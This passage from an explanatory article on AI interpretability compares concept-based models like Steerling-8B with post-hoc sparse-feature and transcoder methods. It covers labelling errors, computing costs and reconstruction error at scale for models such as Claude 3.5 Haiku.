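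Built-in concepts need far more labels before training, but post-hoc features are harder to name afterwards. Feldhus and Kopf note that in one early attempt, GPT-4 described the 307,200 neurons of an older model, but only about 1,000 descriptions predicted the neurons' activity well. Sparse features are easier to describe than neurons, but mistakes are still common. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test every two-digit addition, and a concept like "harmful request" can't be tested exhaustively.

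The features may also split up concepts in ways that don't suit the user. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. To count how often the model relied on one idea, a user would have to group features by hand. Steerling-8B's library at least starts from descriptions of what texts are about. On the other hand, an ordinary model hasn't been trained to match concept labels.

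The post-hoc approach is also the only one that leaves an existing chatbot intact. Researchers have applied it to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced but which are both far more capable than any concept-based chatbot. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100, compared with the 161,000 GPU-hours used to pretrain Steerling-8B. Outsiders can apply the approach to open models themselves, but they depend on the developer for closed ones. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

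Larger chatbots are harder to explain this way. Gao and colleagues found that with the same number of active features, a larger model needs a larger autoencoder to reach the same error, and the error falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku fit that pattern. Its transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The 18-layer model's transcoder had an error of 11.5% with 10 million features and 88 active per token.
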